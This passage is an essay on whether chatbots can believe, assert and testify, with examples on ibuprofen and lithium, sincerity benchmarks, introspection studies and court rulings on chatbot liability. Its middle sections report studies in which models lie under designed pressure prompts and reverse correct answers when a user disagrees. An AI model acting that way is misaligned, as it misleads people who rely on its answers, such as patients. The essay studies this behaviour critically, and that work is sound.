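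Sebastian Kletzl reads Stella's sentence as short for "According to biologists, modern humans evolved from Homo erectus", which she does believe. A chatbot's sentence might likewise be short for "According to medical texts, ibuprofen can raise lithium levels". But the patient wants to know about the lithium level in her own blood, and she would have to infer that from the texts herself.

Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, contrasts the dominant "belief view" with her "statement view", on which hearers learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs. Zimmerman (2008), in another review titled *Learning from Words*, finds her argument successful. On her view, the words must be reliable, safe and sensitive. Roughly, they are safe if the speaker could not easily have said something false, and sensitive if the speaker would not have said the same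 thing had it been false.

If Lackey is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs does not rule it out as a source of knowledge, but its words still have to meet these conditions. Lackey's speakers meet them because Stella follows the evidence and Bertha's surgeon arranged for Bertha's errors and lies to cancel out. The surgeon doesn't need to know where any particular deer is, and developers can similarly make a model's answers reliable without knowing the answer to every question it will get. However, the answers also have to stay true when something in the instructions favors a false one.

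### What a model's belief could be

Even a patient who cares only whether a pharmacist's statements are reliable has reason to consider what she believes, because her beliefs help predict when her statements will be false. If she is mistaken about lithium, she needs better information, but if she knows the truth and says otherwise, she is most likely to mislead when she has something to gain.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief* treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions. For someone who takes lithium, believing that ibuprofen raises lithium levels means being disposed to say so when asked, to put the ibuprofen back on the shelf, to feel alarmed after taking some by mistake, and to conclude that a friend on lithium should avoid it too. The pattern counts as belief whatever kind of brain or program produces it. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, since a person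 who robustly acts, thinks and feels like an extravert is an extravert.

On this account, a system without conscious experience would be at best a borderline believer, because feelings are part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests the term "belief*" for the pattern without its conscious side, and expects people will often forget the asterisk. A chatbot has the belief* about lithium if it gives the right answer in many wordings and uses the fact unprompted, for example by not suggesting ibuprofen when someone on lithium asks for a painkiller.

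Some models' answers have been too unstable to support attributing beliefs to them. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 2,000 true statements. The user claimed to know that the statement was correct in one version of the prompt, claimed to know that it was incorrect in another, and claimed not to know in a third. Compared with the neutral version, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35% when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30% when the user called it incorrect. Giving way isn't always a sign that a belief is missing, because a user who claims to know something has offered testimony, and a reasonable person might change her mind in response. But if any user's word can reverse a model's answer to a factual question, the model's disposition to give that answer is not very robust.

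Beliefs also come in degrees. In the Bayesian account that Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, applied to two older OpenAI models, evidence E supports a hypothesis H when

P(H | E) > P(H)

and is irrelevant when the two probabilities are equal. On science questions, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 0.85 without any evidence and 0.94 with a supporting passage, as it should. With a passage that belonged to a different question, its confidence fell to 0.71, although that passage should have made no difference. So its stated confidence responded to evidence, but not in the way a consistent degree of belief would.

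Another approach looks for beliefs inside the model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief. It should be accurate, at least on subjects where the model does well. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a sentence and its negation as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing answers. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), shows why accuracy isn't enough. They used two existing methods to train probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. Probes that did well on ordinary sentences often failed on sentences with "not" inserted, so they were probably detecting something that only correlated with truth in the training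 examples.

The two approaches can disagree about the same chatbot. Suppose it has an internal state that meets all four conditions and represents ibuprofen as raising lithium levels, but it outputs the opposite whenever a company instructs it to favour ibuprofen. The chatbot believes the truth and contradicts it if belief is judged by the internal state. If belief is judged by dispositions, the case is mixed, and whether the chatbot believes the truth depends on whether the company's instructions count as normal circumstances or as interference.

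### Separating lies from errors

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, choose a practical definition. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Let B be this belief, S the model's statement under pressure and T the truth. The model is inaccurate if B differs from T, and it lies if S differs from B and it intends the receiver to believe S. Applied to ibuprofen's effect on lithium levels, this gives four possibilities:

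| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises them | Raises them | Yes | No |
| Raises them | Lowers them | Yes | Yes |
| Lowers them | Lowers them | No | No |
| Lowers them | Raises them | No | Yes |

The last row is Bertha's case, in which she says something true because she is mistaken and also lies about what she believes. The third row is an honest mistake, which would harm the patient as much as the lie in the second row.

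The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, a "pressure prompt" that people wrote to encourage a false statement, and neutral questions about the same proposition. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including asking a model to defend a falsehood it has already produced, to supply made-up statistics, or to continue a draft containing false claims. The researchers asked the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having no belief, so it could not count as lying. A second language model identified the answer in each response, and a program compared the answers. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts about lying matched those of the automated method in 86.4%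 of cases.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Among the ten models whose lie rates they list, the rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The results show that a model can have the right answer and still not give it. They don't show how often chatbots lie in ordinary use, because the pressure prompts were chosen to produce lies and newer models have replaced all of those tested.

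The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Intent to deceive is also harder to establish than a contradiction between what a model says and what it believes. Ren and colleagues built the intent into the situations and did not check for it in each answer. Suppose a prompt casts the model as a press officer for a painkiller company, and the model writes that ibuprofen has no effect on lithium. It might be lying, or it might be playing a character, as an actor does.

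To check their labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. Its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This confirms that the model could identify the false sentence as false. It is weaker evidence of deception, since an actor would also admit after the play that a line was untrue. But whether the model was lying or acting makes no difference to a patient who reads the press officer's statement. Audi's worry about Stella applies in both cases, because what the source says depends on what someone has told it to say.

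### Telling belief from fact

A sincere speaker says what she believes, which may not be true. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested whether models distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. Their published article, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a true or false statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is always yes. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the statement was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

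According to a Nature Asia press release on the article, models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user expressed it in the first person. For beliefs attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy dropped by an average of only 1.6%. Since the models could evidently report that Mary had a false belief, it is unlikely that they simply failed to grasp that people can believe falsehoods. They tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

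A follow-up study supports this explanation. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave 10 open-weight models the same kind of question with 18 different expressions, including "believe". With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true statements than for false ones. The researchers classified about 43% of the models' written reasoning as mainly checking whether the statement was true. On false statements, this kind of reasoning led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

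When Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that forbade fact-checking, accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore do the task much better than their first answers suggested, but they had been fact-checking instead. Correcting false claims is useful if a patient believes that ibuprofen is safe with lithium, but less useful if her doctor wants a record of what she believes.

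### A sentence nobody can sincerely assert

It would be absurd for the pharmacist to say "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, but I don't believe that it can," even though the sentence could be true, since a speaker can fail to believe a fact about ibuprofen. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed this puzzle in the 1940s. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the pharmacist would imply a belief in the first half of the sentence and deny having it in the second.

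Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to test whether language models connect assertions with what speakers believe. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models, each with and without written reasoning. They turned 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", into Moorean sentences ("but I don't believe that"), coherent ones ("but that's okay") and contradictions ("but it isn't"). The models judged whether each sentence made sense when a speaker called Robin sincerely said it. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them.

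The models generally accepted paraphrases no more often than the original, so they had not simply memorised a bad string of words. In another test, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply believing it, so the combination should no longer seem odd. The models' acceptance of it rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without. Acceptance of the coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively with the same change of setting.

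Zheng and colleagues then asked where these judgments came from. In the theory they used, a listener works out a speaker's situation by imagining what a speaker would say in each possible one:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s before anyone speaks, S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say u, and L(s | u) is the probability the listener gives s after hearing u. If a speaker would never say u in some situation, the listener should rule that situation out. The researchers had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various sentences in 12 situations. Separately, they had it rate how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said.

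The two sets of ratings were often inconsistent. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When rating what Robin would say, most of the models ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that" and predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. But when given the Moorean sentence and asked to rate situations, they rated this one as a likely explanation. With reasoning on, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own ratings of the speaker had excluded, compared with 2% to 34% with reasoning off. In one part of the study, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling the paradox instead of working out what Robin must believe.

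The mismatch means that a model can judge correctly what a sincere speaker may say without applying any consistent picture of such a speaker. Its own answers could follow the conventions of sincerity in the same way. But the mismatch doesn't show that the models lack beliefs. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and larger models might do better. People might also give inconsistent ratings, since someone can hear that a sentence is odd without being able to say why.

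### Rules for sincere answers

Developers train their models to follow rules about sincerity. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies honesty norms to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both sides know don't directly express Claude's own views. Claude doesn't lie if it writes a persuasive essay in favour of ibuprofen at a user's request, but it is not supposed to tell even a white lie when it speaks for itself.

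Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not, by default, make intentionally untrue statements. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding also counts as misleading. Role-play and persuasive writing are acceptable because the user has set the terms. A user can explicitly waive the rule against lying, but a company that builds a product on the model can't waive it on the user's behalf. A pharmacy chain therefore could not properly instruct its chatbot to tell patients that ibuprofen is safe with lithium.

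Both sets of rules depend on the listener knowing what kind of statement she is getting. That works in a private conversation, but less clearly in the case of the painkiller company's press officer, where the person who asked for the statement knows it is a performance and the patient who later reads it doesn't. Anthropic's constitution treats helping someone else deceive as a question about harm, not about Claude's own honesty. Under MASK's definition, the same press release could count as a lie.

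A rule that models should assert only what they believe can have an effect even if models have no beliefs. Developers can use it to train a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question, and to indicate when it is playing a role. On Lackey's view, this may be all the sincerity a patient needs if the neutral answers are reliable and the training works, though a written rule is not evidence that the training works.

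### Reports about inner states

A patient can check a chatbot's statement about lithium in a reference book, but she cannot look up whether the chatbot found her question interesting. Petruzella (2025) argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people treat chatbots' statements inconsistently. They dispute a chatbot's claims about history or law, accept its corrections and complain when it is evasive, as they would with a human informant but not with a thermometer. Yet they dismiss a sentence such as "I find this problem interesting" without considering it.

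People usually justify this by pointing out that the model learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Petruzella replies that it learned history the same way. People also tend to accept a model's denial that it has feelings but explain away its claim to have them, although training shapes both. Petruzella objects that people reject these reports because of the kind of thing that produced them, and would do so whatever the evidence. Petruzella does not argue that models have feelings or that anyone should believe their reports.

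One reply is that chatbots, like friends, are more reliable on some subjects than others. Training text about lithium goes back to doctors who observed patients, and its mistakes can be discovered. Similarly, a model trained on accurate history can produce true sentences about history. But human descriptions of feelings are evidence about human beings, so a model trained on accurate accounts of human boredom does not learn from them whether it is bored itself. This difference weakens Petruzella's comparison with history.

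Petruzella accepts some asymmetry but thinks it proves less than it seems to. People believe one another's reports of pain without an outside record to check them against, perhaps because other people are biologically similar to them. But biology alone can't be the standard, since most people are much less confident that insects are conscious than that other mammals are. A sceptic should therefore say in advance which features of a model would count as evidence. Petruzella also points to patients with depersonalisation disorder, who sincerely report feeling like automatons with no inner life, although they plainly still have experiences.

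The reply about reliability can justify giving little weight to a model's claim that it has feelings. But Petruzella seems to be right that the reply gives no reason to trust a denial any more than a claim. If developers train a model to deny having feelings, its denials are mainly evidence of that training.

Petruzella separates claims about conscious experience from reports about how a system is working, such as "I'm uncertain about this". The second kind is easier to test, because researchers can compare the reports with what happens inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named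 the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injection when there was none, so the successes were not lucky guesses. Since the concept had not appeared in the conversation, the model could not have found it by rereading the text.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal activity, it more often answered that it had meant the word and gave a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its internal state, although the reason it gave was invented.

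Other tests gave less favourable results. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open-weight models questions about grammar and word prediction, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model had special access to its own workings, its answers should have predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model, but they did not.

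Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on large open-weight models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026). They found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the injected concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. A model's report that something has changed may therefore deserve more belief than its report of what changed. Even a correct report of the concept leaves open whether the model felt anything.

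## Who answers for what a model says

If the pharmacist is wrong about ibuprofen and lithium, the patient can ask her to explain herself, and a professional body can discipline her. The philosopher Robert Brandom built an account of assertion around this kind of answerability. Like Marsili, he holds in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that a speaker must defend her claim if someone challenges it. On his account, she also licenses others to repeat the claim and reason from it on her authority.

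The licence lets people pass challenges back to the person who gave it. Suppose the patient tells her sister, who also takes lithium, that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels. If the sister asks how she knows, the patient can answer that her pharmacist told her. The sister can ask the pharmacist, who can point to a database entry. If the pharmacist turns out to have had no grounds, the patient and her sister are no longer entitled to the claim either, unless they have other reasons for it. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of what each is committed to and entitled to say.

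Making a claim commits the speaker to other claims. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) borrows an example from Brandom, in which someone who says that an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. A claim can also commit the speaker to acting. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't grasped what the words mean.

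### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's account to argue that a machine's outputs cannot be testimony. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert a claim is to act, and whoever asserts it is responsible for it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's outputs, taken by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

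Some writers argue that a language model's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the model. They call the lack of such a person a testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap" that ethicists worry about when a machine does harm and no person seems to be to blame.

Most ethicists who write about AI accept the second premise, though for different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine her feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and tone of voice. Nothing would count as remorse in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, but their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible, including the view that nothing that happens to a chatbot is bad enough for it to count as a sanction.

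Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before anyone relies on it, and because people pay more attention to what machines do than to what they output. Many people object to weapons that choose whom to kill, for example, but Sparrow and Flenady think it is no better if a program only prints a list of targets and soldiers routinely attack them.

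The last step of the argument is the weakest. The rings in a tree stump are a reason to think that the tree was eighty years old, although nobody vouches for them. Brandom accepts something similar about a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person can observe a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis. They add that she is then responsible for those beliefs. They are right, but the outputs can't be worthless until she accepts that responsibility, because then she would have no good reason to vouch for the machine.

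So the fourth claim follows from the third only if testimony is the only way a sentence can support a belief. The third claim does support the weaker conclusion that the patient can't take the chatbot's word for it as she can take the pharmacist's. If her sister challenges her and she replies "The chatbot said so", the sister can question the chatbot, and it may well generate good reasons. But if the reasons are bad, it hasn't broken a commitment. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justifying a statement and excusing oneself for making it. "The machine said so" may excuse the patient for repeating a falsehood, but to justify the statement she would have to explain why she thinks the machine is reliable.

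One of Sparrow and Flenady's supporting points is weaker now that companies connect language models to software that acts. They observed that ChatGPT could report that red things aren't green but could not stop at a red light, so it lacked the practical side of the concept of red. A pharmacy could now have its chatbot warn about ibuprofen and also block the sale, which would make its behaviour consistent with its warning. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that nobody could hold the chatbot responsible if it failed to block the sale, which is enough for their argument.

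They leave it to the community to decide who may vouch for a machine, and compare this to judges making common law, where each decision guides later ones but later judges can overturn it. A person who vouches usually needs some way to check that the machine is working, and a record of sound judgment that her peers recognise, but she does not always need to be able to explain how it works inside. Communities can also make someone answer for outputs she had no way to check. If a pharmacy chain required one night-shift pharmacist to approve hundreds of chatbot answers an hour, her name would be under every answer, but it would be unfair to blame her for mistakes she had no time to check for.

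### Speaking through a chatbot

A spokesperson who announces that a painkiller is safe makes what philosophers call a proxy assertion, an assertion on her company's behalf. If it is false, reporters will blame the company, whether or not she believed it. Arora applied the idea to machines in *Proxy Assertions and Agency* (2024). Butlin and Viebahn deny that language models can assert anything themselves, but accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, adds the condition that a human principal must have authorised or adopted the output.

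Adoption is the simpler case, as when the pharmacist signs a letter containing the chatbot's sentence about lithium. Authorisation in advance is more puzzling, because the customer sees a sentence that nobody at the company has read.

A company can tell someone something that none of its staff has read. When a bank's software prints millions of statements, the bank tells each customer her balance, although no employee has looked at the figure. The bank did choose the wording and the rule for filling in the number. A company also speaks through its call-centre workers, who make up their own sentences but understand them and can be asked to defend them. A company's chatbot makes up new sentences too, but if it can't answer for them, only people can, as with the bank's software.

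What the company has authorised plausibly depends on the subject. A pharmacy chain that puts a chatbot on its website and invites questions about medicines has authorised answers about medicines, including ones it didn't foresee. If a customer gets the same chatbot to discuss the French Revolution, the chain has not told anyone anything about the French Revolution. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* advises companies to consider what they have made a chatbot available to say. It also separates whether a chatbot's promise binds the company from whether it misleads the customer. A chatbot with no authority to waive a fee may not bind the company by promising to waive it, but the promise can still mislead a customer into thinking the company will.

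The idea that a company asserts what its chatbot says fits general-purpose chatbots less well, because their makers invite questions about almost everything. If every answer were an assertion by the company, the company would be telling some users that ibuprofen raises lithium levels and others that it lowers them. Large organisations do contradict themselves, so this alone is not decisive, but the company would also have committed itself to millions of claims that nobody there could list or defend. The company seems instead to vouch for the chatbot's general reliability, to whatever extent it advertises it. Similarly, a company that makes thermometers vouches for their reliability without asserting each temperature they show.

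### Chatbots in court

Court rulings show whom people expect to answer for a chatbot's statements. They are weaker evidence about who asserted those statements, because the law can make people pay for harm they didn't do themselves, such as a bite by their dog. Similarly, Marsili's drug company director accepts liability for a leaflet without asserting its contents.

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in 2024. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha describe the case in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Mr Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website stated that he could not claim it afterwards, and Air Canada refused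 to pay. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate.

Moffatt used the chatbot before the release of ChatGPT, so it was probably not a language model like today's. But the tribunal reasoned that a customer cannot be expected to know which part of an airline's website is right, and that reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will reason in much the same way, though it leaves open how much supervision of a chatbot would count as reasonable.

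DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2026 German case in which a consumer organisation sued a cosmetic treatment company over a claim made by its generative chatbot. The chatbot had told a visitor that the company's two directors, the television doctors "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had a specialist qualification. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human decision lay behind the answer, and that the texts supplied to it contained no such claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument because the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control what it said. The company had shown this control after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court compared the chatbot to software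 that assembles contracts without anyone reading them. It also permitted an appeal.

The Hamm court therefore accepted that a company can be responsible for a statement that nobody there wrote, read or wanted. This fits authorisation by subject, since customers of a clinic are bound to ask about its doctors' qualifications. DLA Piper adds that a California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

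Courts have disagreed more about chatbots and search tools that answer questions on any subject. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document he asked about, OpenAI's notices told users that it made mistakes, and he soon found out that the story was untrue and did not publish it. On this reasoning, a warning can affect whether an output presents a claim as true. The ruling would help a company less if its user had believed the story.

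In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had falsely claimed on the social network X that the German campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own because it appeared on an account that xAI ran.

Munich's regional court applied similar reasoning to Google in LG München I (2026). Google's search box had suggested searching for a publisher together with the German word for a scam. The AI summary above the results for that search began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices. It linked two publishers to disreputable companies, although none of the pages it cited made that connection. Google argued that it was only showing what other people had written, and that users could check the links. The court answered that the summary had its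 own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. A newspaper is liable for a false headline even if readers could find the truth on an inside page, and the court thought the same should hold here. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

The court also noted that if Google did not answer for the summary, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the summary's claims did not appear in the linked pages. The court solved this legal version of Sparrow and Flenady's problem by assigning the statement to the party that could control the system. But according to the magazine Security Management, it also held that the summaries have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. The court thus treated the same sentence as Google's own statement when deciding liability, but as an algorithm's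 product when deciding whether it was protected. That combination is easier to understand as a decision about who should bear the risk than as a finding that Google had asserted anything.

Google told The Decoder that its summaries are designed to reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). A Berlin court took roughly that view in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. A perfume company had objected to summaries that named its brands next to links for cheaper imitations, but the court treated the summaries as a new format for search results and found no infringement. This decision is easier to reconcile with the ruling that AI Overviews are Google's own words than it looks, because the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other sites said, and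 a person who accurately reports someone else's claim does not necessarily assert it.

In September the Regional Court of Aachen took the same view as the court in Munich. People who searched for why a chief physician had left his post got an account of a serious criminal allegation and the proceedings that followed. The proceedings were real but involved a different former professor. The doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in late August, and Google replied in mid-September that it would do nothing. The court then ordered Google to stop, without hearing from the company first. Google can still challenge the order. Google settled the Munich case after announcing an appeal, so no higher court has decided between the two views.

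The Aachen answer is a clear case of a false statement with no human author. Each source was right about its own subject, and the system produced the falsehood by combining them. Either Google asserted it by proxy or nobody did, in which case a sentence can ruin a man's reputation without anyone having said it. Sparrow and Flenady's argument supports the second description, strange as it sounds, unless Google has vouched for the answer.

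In the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to get a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Public figures who sue for defamation there must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If nobody at Google had read a sentence, it is hard to say who there could have known it was false. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory, which relies on what Google's chatbot allegedly revealed about the company. A court would thus have to accept the chatbot's output about Google while rejecting its output about Starbuck. A source can be reliable on one subject and not on another, but a model has no obvious way to find out what Google's managers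 knew, so its output on that question is poor evidence. A complaint from Starbuck to Google about specific false statements would be much better evidence, because it would show what people at the company had the chance to read.

### Passing on model text

Many people read model-generated text under a person's name, in an email, a report or a forum post. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that people should not share such text as if someone had written it. The argument would apply even if the text matched word for word what a person might have written, because readers care about the thinking behind it.

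Part of that concern is reputation. Someone who makes a public claim stakes some of her reputation on it, because others keep track of whether she was right, often separately for each subject, so that they know whom to believe. If she can later say that a chatbot wrote it, she has staked nothing, and her track record becomes less useful to everyone.

Answering for a text also includes answering follow-up questions about it. A reader may want an example or a definition, or want to know which alternatives the writer considered and what she is least sure of. A writer who produced her own paragraph, even a clumsy one, can usually answer, and her mistakes may help a reader work out what she meant. Someone who pasted in a model's paragraph may only be able to ask the model again.

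Benson-Tilsen also wants to trace claims to their origin. Suppose David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their opinion from Eve, David has one witness instead of two. Text without sources hides this dependence and makes one person's claim look like a consensus. The same problem arises when many people paste in answers from one model, or when hundreds of websites copy a press release.

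The essay argues that people who share model text containing something surprising either haven't investigated it, and so don't know enough to post it, or have investigated it, and so could write something better themselves. The second claim is too strong. A pharmacist who writes poorly in her patients' language may know exactly what she wants to tell them and get a clearer leaflet from a model than she could write. She can check every sentence and answer questions about it. Similarly, a politician who delivers a speechwriter's draft is still making the assertions in it. Benson-Tilsen allows that the objection weakens the more a person changes the text, but a careful reader might check a draft thoroughly and find nothing to change. The test should be whether she would have changed it if it had been wrong, and whether she is willing to answer for it.

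One reader compared language models to players in a live role-playing game. The characters have no reputation outside the game, but in one game the reader joined, they solved a real logic puzzle together. The reader suggested that models might also do serious thinking in character. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models of the time could not match people at this. Even if models improve, the comparison supports only the quality of their text. It doesn't address the worry about reputation, because a player can disown whatever her character said. A narrower version of the thesis also avoids the dispute about machine minds, because even if a model could testify, its text would be the model's testimony and not that of the person who pasted it.

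The essay's claim that model text can't be questioned and lacks sources also needs qualifying. A chatbot answers follow-up questions, and one that searches the web can link to the page it used, which is more than many people do in conversation. These features help the chatbot's user, but they help someone reading a pasted paragraph only if the sender includes the links and says where the text came from.

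A citation in a court filing should let the judge find an earlier decision, and the lawyer who signs the filing vouches for it. In the 2023 case of the two American lawyers who cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, one lawyer did the research and the other signed the filing without reading the decisions. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined them 5,000 dollars and objected especially that they had stood by the citations after the court and their opponents questioned whether the decisions existed. In Brandom's terms, they kept to a commitment they could not defend.

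The Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) shows how far an invented claim can spread when people are entitled to repeat what they are told. A lawyer drafted an order that cited two decisions that did not exist, and the trial judge signed it. This gave the citations a court's authority until an appeals court noticed and threw out the order. The research institute HIIG similarly observes that a defamatory statement by an AI bot became part of a wider exchange.

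The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI, mostly citations. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025 and has kept growing. It includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so it can't show what share of filings contain invented citations. It does show that the threat of fines has not made everyone check, even though citations are unusually easy to check because a decision either exists or doesn't. A patient whose friend sends them a pasted paragraph about lithium has no lawyer's signature to rely on and no opposing lawyer to look up the references.

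### Certificates for flat claims

Jülich proposes a condition that an AI system would have to meet before making a claim, whereas courts usually deal with a false statement after people have read it. In high-stakes matters, including health, law and public affairs, the system could flatly assert or deny a claim only if it could produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined".

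The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematician may assert something only once she has a construction that proves it. For example, without a proof or a refutation, Brouwer would not even assert that the digit 7 either does or doesn't occur infinitely often in the decimal expansion of pi. Similarly, "undetermined" in Jülich's proposal describes what the system is entitled to say and leaves open whether the claim is true.

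Jülich illustrates the rule with an imaginary chatbot and a cabinet secretary suspected of corruption over oil leases. The declared standard for serious corruption requires, among other things, a payment of at least 500,000 dollars. Let θ be this threshold, and let the available records show that the payment lay somewhere between ℓ and u. On this part of the question, the system follows the rule

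yes if ℓ ≥ θ; no if u < θ; Undetermined otherwise

At first the records support only a range from 300,000 to 800,000 dollars, which includes the threshold, so the system may say neither yes nor no. A congressional committee later publishes findings that narrow the range to between 760,000 and 840,000 dollars, and the payment now counts as large enough. The committee also finds that the secretary accepted the money in exchange for favourable terms, which the standard also requires, so the system may assert that he engaged in serious corruption.

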